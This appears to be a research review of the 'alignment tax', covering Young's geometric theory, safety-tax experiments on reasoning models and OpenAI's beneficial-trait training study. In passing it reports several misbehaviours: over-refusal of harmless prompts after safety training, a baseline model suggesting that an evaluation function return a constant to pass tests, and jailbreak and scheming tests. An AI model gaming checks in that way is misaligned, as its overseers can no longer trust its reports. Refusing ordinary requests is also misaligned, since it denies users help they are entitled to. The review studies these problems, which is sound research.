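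The team used Orca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, in place of safety data, so they measured a trade-off between two sets of ordinary instructions. The "safety" in the title refers to the theory. The experiment is weak evidence about refusals but good evidence that such a trade-off can occur without any ethical content.

### The geometry of a trade-off

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) defines the tax mathematically. At each layer, a network represents its input as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, a vector v of length 1. Each capability also has a direction c, in which moving the representation raises the score on that capability fastest. Alignment training shifts the representation by a vector δ whose length is at most B, the budget. Safety then changes by v·δ and the capability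 by c·δ.

The tax rate is

τ = ‖P v‖²

where P v is the projection of v onto the capability subspace, the space that the capability directions span. The tax rate is the squared length of that projection, so it lies between 0 and 1. With a single capability it equals cos²α, where α is the angle between v and c. For any capability change Δc, the largest possible safety gain is

Δs = Δc cos α + sin α √(B² − Δc²)

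When the directions are at right angles, τ is 0 and there is no trade-off, so training can use the whole budget for safety without reducing the capability. When safety lies entirely inside the capability subspace, τ is 1. Young calls this a full trade-off, in which any gain in safety requires a loss of capability.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the capability direction is (1, 0), about 53 degrees apart. The projection of the safety direction onto the capability axis has length 0.6, so the tax rate τ is 0.6² = 0.36. A shift of length B that leaves the capability unchanged has to go along the second axis, and it gains 0.8B of safety. Young's general formula for this tax-free safety, B√(1 − τ), gives the same result.

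To get the remaining 0.2B, training has to shift the representation along the safety direction itself. That changes the capability by +0.6B, which is a gain, so there is no tax at all in this example. A tax appears if the safety direction is (−0.6, 0.8), which has the same tax rate of 0.36. With B = 1:

| Shift | Capability change | Safety gain, direction (0.6, 0.8) | Safety gain, direction (−0.6, 0.8) |
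| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | +0.6 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The tax rate τ is a square, so it loses the sign of the overlap between the safety and capability directions. It measures how strongly the two are linked, but someone who computed only τ for a real model could not tell whether to expect a loss or a gain in capability. The name "tax" is misleading when safety and capability rise together, a case the paper covers in a corollary on negative taxes. Young's description of a tax rate of 1 is right only if the directions are opposed.

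Young also predicts how the tax rate changes with the size of the model. One part of the rate comes from fitting many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, and it shrinks as models grow. If m capabilities overlap with safety only by accident, this part is about m/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so 100 such capabilities in 4,096 dimensions would add about 0.024. The other part comes from the tasks themselves and does not shrink. Young's examples are persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry, which overlaps with knowing how to make dangerous compounds. To separate the two parts, researchers could measure the tax rate for each task across a family of models of different sizes and see which rates keep falling.

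This would fit Bai and colleagues' finding that small models lost ability and large ones did not. Young lists several earlier results that the theory can accommodate, including model averaging and methods that steer safety updates away from reasoning, but does not claim them as evidence. Those results would also fit any other theory that allows for anything from no trade-off to a full one. Young leaves testing the theory's predictions to future work.

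The theory also needs strong assumptions. Safety and capabilities must correspond to straight directions, and safety to one direction or very few. The shift has to be small, since a large one could turn the directions themselves. The simple version treats every direction as equally hard to move in, though Young shows how to relax this. The theory describes average behavior, so it doesn't cover people who try to break the safeguards. It also takes the safety direction as given, and moving along it easily is no use if it fails to capture what the developer meant by safety.

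Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give some reason to doubt that safety occupies a separate part of the network. In five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters, they identified the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most. They then trained the aligned models further, on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. This part improved mathematics more than an equally large part along random directions did. It also made the models trained on harmful examples more harmful.

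The researchers conclude that the model's behavior is generally sensitive to changes in these directions, whatever the training is for. When they directly compared weight changes in the models they had safety-tuned themselves, the change from mathematics training overlapped more with the change from safety training than the change from harmful training did. Harmful and ordinary prompts also produced internal activity in overlapping directions, and the overlap was sometimes greater than between two sets of harmful prompts.

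This does not refute Young, because Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that carry most of the activity, and a single refusal direction could control the behavior while carrying little of that activity. The results are harder to reconcile with Chen, Wang and colleagues' finding that the neurons for reasoning were mostly distinct from those for safety. Both findings could be true, since one team measured the activity of single neurons and the other measured combined changes to many weights. If both are true, safety and mathematics can share weights without sharing their most important neurons, so training for one could still overwrite weights the other uses.

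SafeLoRA tries to protect safety by restricting later weight changes to the alignment directions, which should also restrict what a model can learn. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that SafeLoRA made two Llama models safer and less accurate on all four fine-tuning datasets. Qwen models did not follow this pattern, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on science questions became less accurate and less safe.

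### Ethical content or any further training?

Overwriting would happen with any new data. Fine-tuning a model to draft contracts could damage its French in the same way as fine-tuning it to refuse requests for bomb recipes. The amount of damage would depend on the training method and on how far the new behavior is from the old, and the ethical content matters only because it affects that distance. Young's accidental overlaps aren't specific to ethics either, since they come from packing any set of features into too few dimensions.

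Whether rewards conflict depends on what the harmlessness data contain. They conflict when the harmlessness data reward refusing a request that the helpfulness data reward answering, so the problem should be worst on requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless. Other goals can conflict in the same way, as when a developer rewards both brevity and thoroughness. Training on honesty or concern for third parties would cause a conflict only where those values call for a different answer from the one the user wants. Young's permanent overlaps also depend on content, because they arise where the same skill is both dangerous and useful.

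To test whether the ethical content of harmlessness training caused a particular loss, a developer could train a second copy of the model on the same amount of neutral data, chosen to change its behavior about as much as the harmlessness training did. If both copies get worse at mathematics by the same amount, the ethical content did not cause the loss.

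## Does safety fine-tuning make reasoning models worse at reasoning?

A reasoning model writes out long chains of steps before it answers. Developers usually make one by training an ordinary assistant further, either on worked solutions or with reinforcement learning. This extra training tends to weaken the model's refusals, so a developer may want another round of safety training at the end. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, included such a stage when it trained R1, the open reasoning model it released in January 2025, and aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested safety training at this point and found large losses in reasoning scores, an effect now named after the paper's title.

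### The original experiment

Huang and colleagues studied three existing reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each, s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They report that all three began as the same ordinary assistant, Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct, and differ in their reasoning training. They used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with model responses, updating all the weights and going through the examples five times.

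They used two safety datasets. They made the first, DirectRefusal, by adding the same thinking step ("I should not answer this question!") before each refusal in an existing collection. The second, SafeChain, comes from another research group and contains long reasoning written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. In one example, someone asks for classified details of FBI investigations, and the reasoning covers why the person might want them, the fact that sharing them is illegal, and how to refuse politely. Fine-tuning on eight graphics processors took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 minutes with SafeChain.

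To measure safety, the team asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and had a classifier judge the answers. They measured reasoning on 30 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, on GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level) and on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The results for s1.1-32B, in percent, were:

| Model | Harmful answers | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average of the three |
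| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary assistant | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 |
| After reasoning training | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |

DirectRefusal removed almost all the harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points. The model then scored below the ordinary assistant on all three tests, so it lost more accuracy than reasoning training had added.

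SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the average benchmark score by 7.1 points. That drop is less reliable than it looks because the average gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH500, and nearly half of the drop comes from the model solving 9 AIME problems instead of 12.

GPQA is the only reasoning benchmark the paper reports for the other two models. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points and cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3% in the DeepSeek model and from 29.5% to 1.2% in LIMO. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by one point but reduced its harmful answers only to 42.1%. LIMO's score fell eight points with SafeChain, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, to 30.5%.

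Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety when models are trained for one and then the other. The LIMO result is hard to describe as a trade-off, because the model lost reasoning accuracy without becoming safer.

### Did the models get worse, or stop answering?

Ten minutes of training on refusals could, strangely, make a model worse at mathematics than it was before it learned to reason, perhaps partly because it refused some of the problems. DirectRefusal's 1,000 examples contained no harmless questions, so a model that answered everything with "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal would have fitted them very well. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the trained models refused mathematics problems, so we can't tell how much of a lower score came from refusals and how much from worse reasoning.

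*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that refusals contributed. Huang is also the first author of *Safety Tax*. The researchers worked mostly with s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. Before safety training, it refused none of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest. After DirectRefusal, it refused half of them, often with stock phrases from the training data. Training on only 10 of the 1,000 examples had almost the same effect. The model's MATH500 answers after training also shared little wording with its answers before training. The researchers attribute this to the same stock phrases, which suggests that the model was refusing mathematics problems too.

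Another sign comes from R1-ACT, a dataset of 959 examples in which a model works out what a request means, judges whether it is harmful, and then either helps or stops and leaves the final answer blank. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions with up to ten options each. Random guessing would get about 10%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. It may have learned to leave the answer blank, or it may have run out of space, since the researchers allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer together. Before safety training it scored only 28.7%, half the score of the ordinary assistant it came from.

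### Rewriting the refusals in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from the style of the safety data, which differed from the model's own because other models or people had written the data. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement, has the model rewrite the data before training on it.

They show the model the reasoning from a safety example and ask it to put the reasoning into its own words, then do the same separately with the answer. Sometimes the model never stops reasoning, or it discusses the rewriting task instead of doing it. The researchers catch these failures with the 5,000-token limit and a list of telltale words such as "rephrase", and use the original text for that part instead. They then fine-tune the model on the result with the same settings they use for the original data.

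The rewrites can be very close to the originals. In one DirectRefusal example, "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question." The researchers tried this with DirectRefusal, R1-ACT and STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 reasons about written safety policies. They measured reasoning as the average of four tests and safety as the average share of safe responses on three sets of harmful or jailbreaking prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). The results for s1.1-7B, in percent, were:

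| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting shrank the loss of reasoning from 39 points to 9. The rewritten data still train the model to refuse the same 1,000 requests, so learning to refuse them can't account for most of the original loss. With STAR-1 the gain from rewriting was small, and no version got back to 57.8%. The method also worked on s1.1-32B, where the original DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning average from 68.4% to 47.0% and the rewritten version lowered it to 60.1%. Rewriting made that model somewhat less safe, mainly because it resisted 82.0% of one set of jailbreaks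 instead of 91.6%.

Two further experiments varied the amount of original and rewritten text. When the team increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include a run on 600 original examples, but accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. If those runs had the same setup, results can differ by more than ten points between runs, and the small gain on STAR-1 may be noise.

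Rewriting also brings the text closer to the model's own style and replaces one sentence repeated 1,000 times with many different sentences. Researchers could separate the effects of these two changes by having a different model do the rewriting.

### Who writes the refusals

An experiment in *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that test. The model writes its own refusals for use as training data. The researchers add a sentence before each harmful prompt telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, and the model then generates its reasoning and refusal as usual. It also answers a set of harmless prompts without the added sentence. A safety classifier discards unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest with the added sentence removed.

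Lee and colleagues justify this with an equation that separates the change needed for safety from the change caused by unfamiliar text. Let p be the original model's distribution of responses to a prompt and α the probability that one of them passes the safety classifier. Let p⁺ be the distribution of the model's own passing responses, and r the distribution of the responses used for training, all of which pass. Then

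KL( r ‖ p ) = −ln α + KL( r ‖ p⁺ )

The left side is the distance that training has to move the model. The first term on the right depends only on α, how often the model already responds safely. If α is 20%, the term is ln 5, or about 1.6, regardless of who writes the training text. The last term is the extra distance that arises when the training text differs from the model's own safe responses, and it is zero if the model trains on those. Almost every response to a mathematics problem is safe, so α is close to 1 and a model that trains on its own answers barely has to move.

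The sentence added to harmful prompts changes which refusals the model writes, so the last term isn't exactly zero for those prompts. Lee and colleagues derive a bound on this term and caution that a smaller distance does not by itself guarantee better performance.

The experiment swapped training data between two models of similar size from different families. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on its reasoning average when trained on text that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had generated by the same method, but its average only slipped from 64.9% to 64.4% when it was trained on its own text. The swapped data presumably included the DeepSeek model's answers to harmless prompts, and that model has a lower reasoning average (53.8%), so some of the loss may come from imitating a weaker model. Still, the loss was about twice the gap between the two models' averages.

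They also tested short refusals by removing the reasoning from the refusals but leaving it in the answers to harmless prompts. The reasoning average fell from 67.6% to 64.1% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 44.0% to 42.0% in the smallest Qwen3 model. So training a model to refuse without thinking seems to weaken its reasoning somewhat, but by much less than the 31-point drop Huang and colleagues found.

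### Changing fewer weights

Lee and colleagues also trained seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal and SafeChain. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With DirectRefusal, no model lost more than 4.7 points, and Qwen3-8B gained 1.9. With SafeChain, the changes ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 2.6.

The models were often not much safer either. DirectRefusal lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 35.1% to 24.4%, and made almost no difference in the smallest DeepSeek model. After DirectRefusal, Qwen3-8B also refused 38% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 0.4%, and the smallest Qwen3 model refused 84%. Testing only mathematics would have missed nearly all of the damage.

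Lee and colleagues' own method did better on both counts. In Qwen3-8B, it cut harmful answers on HarmBench to 9.1%, raised over-refusal only to 1.2%, and left the reasoning average slightly higher, at 78.4% compared with 76.1%. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, however, harmful answers fell only from 67.3% to 53.0%, so a model's own refusals don't always make it safe. The researchers say the method needs a model with some safety knowledge from earlier training.

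*Safety Tax* used full fine-tuning, and *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) argues that this choice largely explains the tax. In its experiments, LoRA on refusal data gave about the same safety as full fine-tuning and kept reasoning close to the original level on tests of mathematics, science and programming. A rank-one update, the smallest possible, was enough. Lee and colleagues got much worse results from LoRA with DirectRefusal, possibly because they applied it to the attention layers, while the LoRA paper reports good results from applying it to a part of the network called the MLP.

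Xie and colleagues also tried a version of LoRA. With the original DirectRefusal text, s1.1-7B kept its reasoning ability, but its scores on all three jailbreak and harmful-prompt tests were exactly the same as before, so the training had probably hardly changed the model. With the rewritten text and the same settings, 98.7% of its responses were safe, up from 38.3% before training, and its reasoning average rose from 57.8% to 59.2%.

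### Rewarding safety and correct answers together

Huang and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek had used for its safety stage. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAVeR²* with a method that trains on safety and reasoning at the same time.

The method starts with a short supervised stage on 100 harmful prompts. A stronger model writes the training responses, which assess the request, identify what is wrong with it, refuse, and suggest a safe alternative. This is meant to teach the model the form of a safety check before reinforcement learning.

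The researchers then choose training prompts by difficulty. The model answers each candidate prompt several times, and a prompt's difficulty is one minus its average reward. They drop the easiest tenth, from which the model would learn little, and mostly pick prompts of middling difficulty. When they chose prompts at random instead, training did not stabilize.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful prompts, harmless prompts that look harmful, and problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. For each harmful prompt, GPT-4o separately scores whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the refusal offers anything useful. The model earns a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and for programs that pass their tests. It earns a separate reward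 for recognizing that a harmless prompt is fine and answering it.

At each step the method computes an update that would improve safety, g_s, and one that would improve reasoning, g_r. If they conflict, which means that their inner product g_s·g_r is negative, it removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning:

corrected g_s = g_s − ( g_s·g_r / ‖g_r‖² ) g_r

If g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−0.6, 0.8), their inner product is −0.6, so the corrected update is (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). This is the tax-free shift from the example of Young's theory, applied to the weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the corrected update cannot lower the reasoning reward, and any remaining loss grows with the square of the step size.

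The method weakens this protection by discarding the reasoning problems that conflict most with the safety update before computing g_r, so that the correction removes less of the update. The guarantee then applies only to the remaining problems, and reasoning is most likely to get worse on the discarded ones.

The team applied the method to three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. They measured safety with jailbreak prompts from a set called WildJailbreak and general ability with five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge:

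| Model size (parameters) | Safe responses to jailbreaks, before | After | General average, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 56.0% | 98.0% | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 98.4% | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 56.0% | 100.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

One sizable loss does not show up in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 programming problems, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a drop of about ten problems.

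The tax probably would have stayed low without the correction to the updates. When the researchers left it out, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH500, compared with 93.1% with the correction and 92.8% before safety training. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety score lowered the same model's general average by only about four points. Lee and colleagues also used ordinary reinforcement learning on the smallest Qwen3, and its reasoning average rose slightly, from 45.0% to 45.7%. The losses in these experiments were far smaller than those from full supervised fine-tuning on DirectRefusal.

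The comparison also favors SAVeR² because its models trained on mathematics and programming as well as safety, and the researchers compared them with the models before any of this training. A copy trained on the same problems without the safety rewards might have scored higher, and the difference would be a safety tax that this experiment can't detect. The paper's mathematics defines the tax of each training step relative to a reasoning-only update, but its experiments don't include a model trained that way.

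Over-refusal did get worse. On three sets of harmless prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 4.7% before training and 22.3% afterwards. When trained without the reward for answering harmless prompts, it refused 47.7%.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Other groups have proposed remedies. RealSafe-R1 trains DeepSeek's models on safety reasoning collected from an existing reasoning model and filtered for quality. R1-ACT, one of the datasets that Xie and colleagues rewrote, is meant to bring out safety knowledge that the model already has. RPSA identifies the weights that matter most for reasoning and freezes them during safety training. In tests by Sun, Liu and colleagues, RealSafe-R1 refused 65% of harmless prompts and R1-ACT 49%, so a remedy that keeps reasoning scores up isn't necessarily successful.

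The drop in reasoning that Huang and colleagues found is real. Xie and colleagues got a similar drop when they trained s1.1 models of two sizes on the same refusals. But "unavoidable" is too strong a word for it, because three research teams have since made small reasoning models much safer with little or no loss on reasoning tests. The original loss seems to depend on an unusually harsh training method: a thousand copies of one sentence, no harmless examples, and updates to every weight.

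The evidence also suggests that the main cause is the origin and format of the text, rather than refusal itself. The same refusals did much less damage after the model had rewritten them, and similar data did a lot of damage when a different model had written it. Refusal may still do some damage of its own. With full fine-tuning, s1.1-7B was 9 points below its starting level even when trained on the rewritten refusals, and Xie and colleagues can't say whether the remaining loss came from refusing, from the remaining difference in style, or from the amount of training. None of these teams trained a model on an equal amount of harmless text in an unfamiliar style, which would help to separate the effect of refusal from the effect of style.

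Most of the models in these experiments are small, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the s1.1 models may be especially fragile. They learned to reason from supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, so another 1,000 examples of something else could plausibly undo that training. Commercial developers train for much longer and mix safety data with many other kinds. The only experiment on a model of comparable size to commercial ones is a SAVeR² run on the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The share of harmful requests that got a safe final answer rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share with safe reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The only capability result for that model is on MMLU, where its score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, and MMLU tests knowledge more than long chains of reasoning.

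## Can training on values raise capability scores?

In the best cases, the experiments on reasoning models found that safety training removed almost no ability. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further, claiming that some alignment techniques make a model more capable than it would otherwise be. The post argues that if developers are going to build powerful AI systems anyway, a safety technique that also improves the product will spread because competitors need it. A technique that merely preserves capability gives them no such reason to use it.

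The post's main example is RLHF, which made models' answers less toxic and dangerous. Every leading developer adopted it because it also made the models better at tasks and conversation. According to the post, concern about catastrophic risk probably wasn't the reason.

Developers' adoption of RLHF shows only that the method as a whole is worth having. Every developer would adopt it even if the helpfulness training raised a capability score by 20 points and the harmlessness training lowered it by 2.

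The other examples are weaker. The post cites o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and ability. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its documents that it trained o1 this way. The post also suggests that giving an AI something like empathy, so that it predicts how its actions will affect others and gives weight to their interests, would make it behave better and be more socially competent, but offers no measurements.

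### Replies to the argument

The commenter who doubted that harmlessness training had contributed to the gain from RLHF imagined raters who preferred only helpful responses. The commenter expected the resulting model to be at least as capable, and probably more so, since users often complain about refusals. But the commenter granted that raters who get no instructions about what to look for probably reward ethical and helpful answers together, and that separating the two would take extra work.

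The post's defenders again pointed out that the released GPT-4 differs from the pretrained one in far more than refusals. That doesn't answer the objection, because the same RLHF also trained the model to be helpful.

Another commenter argued that a gain in ability isn't enough if the developer could have gotten a larger one from other training with the same compute. To check for this, researchers need a compute-matched baseline, a model that got the same amount of ordinary training instead.

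A third commenter argued that alignment work could, on average, make today's assistants more useful even if a dangerous advanced AI remained easier to build than a safe one. The post's defenders accepted this point.

There is also a general argument that an agent that already chooses perfectly can't do better at one goal by taking on others. Suppose an agent can pick a plan worth 10 for goal A and nothing for goal B, or a plan worth 8 for A and 5 for B. If it cares only about A, it takes the first. If it weighs both goals equally, it takes the second and gives up 2 on A. Caring about B can never improve its result on A, because an agent that cares only about A already picks the best plan for A.

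Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, which does alignment research, replied to a version of this argument in the comments. He proposed building other agents' interests into the AI's own goal, and suspected that many social skills may depend on this. But that changes what the agent is trying to achieve, so it would not raise the score on A. A better reply is that no current model chooses perfectly. A model in training lacks many useful skills and habits, and data about values could teach some of them faster than ordinary data do, though whether this happens is an empirical question.

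AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* repeats the general claim for policymakers and investors who think of safety as overhead, and argues that alignment research is probably key to staying competitive. The company has a stake in that conclusion.

### OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) reports a compute-matched comparison. The work builds on research into emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The team wanted to know whether good behavior learned in training spreads in the same way.

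The researchers listed fifteen traits and twelve domains, including health, law, education and engineering, and had a language model write conversations that test a given trait in a given domain. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes. This would require new firmware while most of the robots are working. A good answer limits any update to a few robots that are charging, says when to abort, and states the remaining risk. Each conversation has its own such criteria, and the model being trained earns reward for meeting them.

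The baseline model trained entirely on OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning data. The trait model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but 5% of its data came from the trait conversations and the rest from the standard mix.

On new conversations testing seven of the fifteen traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, which mostly shows that the training worked. The team then ran 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice that other researchers or other OpenAI teams had built for other purposes. The trait model beat the baseline on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. Sixteen of the tests used prompts from real user traffic with private details protected. The trait model did better on 14 of these, but the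 average gain was only 3.6 points.

Two more training runs were done to check whether the model improved only because its training data resembled the tests. One left all health and science conversations out of the trait data, and the model still improved on health tests. The other used only health conversations, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. On programming tasks that the model can't solve honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

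The trait model was also harder to push into bad behavior. When the researchers told both models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical advice raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trait model still followed helpful instructions.

### Results on capability tests

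The team also compared the two models at the end of training on four tests of ability, including GPQA Diamond, HMMT (problems from a mathematics competition run by Harvard and MIT students) and SWE-Bench Pro (realistic software engineering tasks).

| Test | Baseline | Trait model | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | 0.715 | 0.762 | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
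| HMMT | 0.662 | 0.710 | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.234 | 0.305 | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The alignment tax relative to the compute-matched baseline is therefore −4.7 points on GPQA and −7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, meaning that the values-trained model scored higher on both. It also scored higher on the other two benchmarks, but neither of those differences is statistically significant. The HMMT difference is as large as the GPQA difference, but its interval is more than twice as wide.

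This comparison has a better reference model than any in the 2021–2023 papers, because both models had the same post-training except for 5% of the data. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude only that alignment improved without a loss of capability. They don't claim that training on values makes a model more capable in general.

That caution is justified because the comparison appears to rest on one training run of each kind. The paper's error bars cover variation between samples on a test, so they don't show how much scores would differ between two runs of the same recipe. Chance probably doesn't explain all of the seven-point difference on SWE-Bench Pro, but a second pair of runs would be much stronger evidence than narrower error bars. The researchers also don't name the model, and its 71.5% on GPQA is low for a leading model in 2026. The result may not carry over to a stronger model that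 has less to gain.

OpenAI also tested its own method on its own model, partly with internal tests that outsiders can't inspect. GPQA, HMMT and SWE-Bench Pro are public, but the two models aren't.

### Refusals went up

The trait model refused in 2.7% of everyday chat conversations, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. If refusals on ordinary tasks rose by the same amount and a refusal scored zero, the score would fall by about 1% of its value, much less than the gains in the table. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the increase in refusals meaningful and accept that the training can make a model more conservative even in ordinary use.

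Refusals increased much more on sensitive topics. Across the alignment tests, they rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. On one set of medical questions they rose from 0.7% to 8.5%, and on a test about emotional dependence on the model from 7% to 40%. Many alignment tests ask for something unsafe, so the developer wants some of these refusals, but a person with a reasonable medical question would not want to be refused.

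Refusals don't explain most of the alignment gains. The team compared the models on 20 tests, including the seven on the trained traits, using only the prompts that both models answered. The trait model did better on 19 of the tests, by 0.110 on average. But on tests of scheming and of deceptive reasoning, the two models scored almost the same on these prompts, so any gain there probably came from refusals.

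### The missing control

Training on the trait data introduced a new kind of conversation and rewarded a particular kind of behavior in it. To separate the two effects, the team trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for generic helpfulness and following instructions. A fair test of value-laden training needs an instruction-following model like this one for comparison.

This control did no better than the baseline on ten tests of alignment, health and mental health, while the trait model did significantly better on seven. So the improvement in conduct came from the rewards for beneficial behavior, not from the conversations alone.

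However, the paper reports only those ten tests for the control. Neither the main text nor the appendices give its scores on GPQA, HMMT, SWE-Bench Pro or instruction following. Without these scores, we can't tell whether the coding gain came from the values. If the control also scored about 0.305 on SWE-Bench Pro, the varied conversations raised the score and the values added nothing. If it scored 0.234, the rewards for beneficial behavior would be the likely cause. OpenAI had already trained the control, so running these tests on it would have taken little extra work.

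### What could explain the coding gain

Jagadeesh and colleagues don't explain the trait model's higher SWE-Bench Pro score, but it may have done less reward hacking. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks rewards a program for passing tests, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to improve a classifier, and the tests only check that its accuracy score is high. The baseline suggested making the evaluation function return a constant, while the trait model suggested training a better classifier. The baseline's approach would fail on a benchmark that catches such tricks.

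We can estimate how large the change would have to be. Suppose that a model solves 35% of the tasks it attempts honestly and fails whenever it tries to cheat. Then

score = (1 − cheating rate) × 0.35

A score of 0.234 implies a cheating rate of about 33%, and 0.305 implies about 13%. Cheating on ordinary engineering tasks would have to fall by about 20 percentage points to account for the whole gain. The drop would have to be larger if models mostly cheat on problems they couldn't have solved anyway, because they would still fail those problems without cheating.

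The evidence that cheating fell this much is mixed. On programming tasks that the model can't solve honestly, the trait model scored 0.364 for avoiding reward hacking and the baseline 0.145, counting only prompts that both answered. But on a different measure of such tasks, reported in an appendix, both models misbehaved about half the time (49.7% and 47.3%). Neither result measures how often the models cheated on SWE-Bench Pro itself.

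Less cheating also can't explain the gain on GPQA, because multiple-choice science questions have no tests to exploit. That gain could come from a more general habit, such as checking assumptions before answering. Training on the metacognitive transparency trait rewards a model for showing its assumptions, uncertainty and self-corrections, which may help it catch more of its own mistakes.

Several of the fifteen traits are closer to professional competence than to ethics. "Dense usefulness" means packing practical value into a short answer. "Bounded initiative" means taking charge of an ambiguous task and moving it forward in steps that someone can review and reverse. "Controlled exploration" means considering different approaches before settling on one. A software engineer with all three would probably do well on SWE-Bench Pro. The trait model also did better on a test of whether a model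 asks unnecessary clarifying questions, and an agent that stops to ask a question during a benchmark may never finish the task.

Other traits, such as fairness and protecting the weaker party, are clearly ethical. One of the traits is corrigibility, which Jagadeesh and colleagues describe as openness to correction. It includes finding out what people intend and accepting shutdown. People who want AI systems to follow instructions want this too, so the experiment doesn't compare a model that has its own values with one that defers to people. The trait model learned some values of its own and some deference, and no run in the paper varies the proportion.

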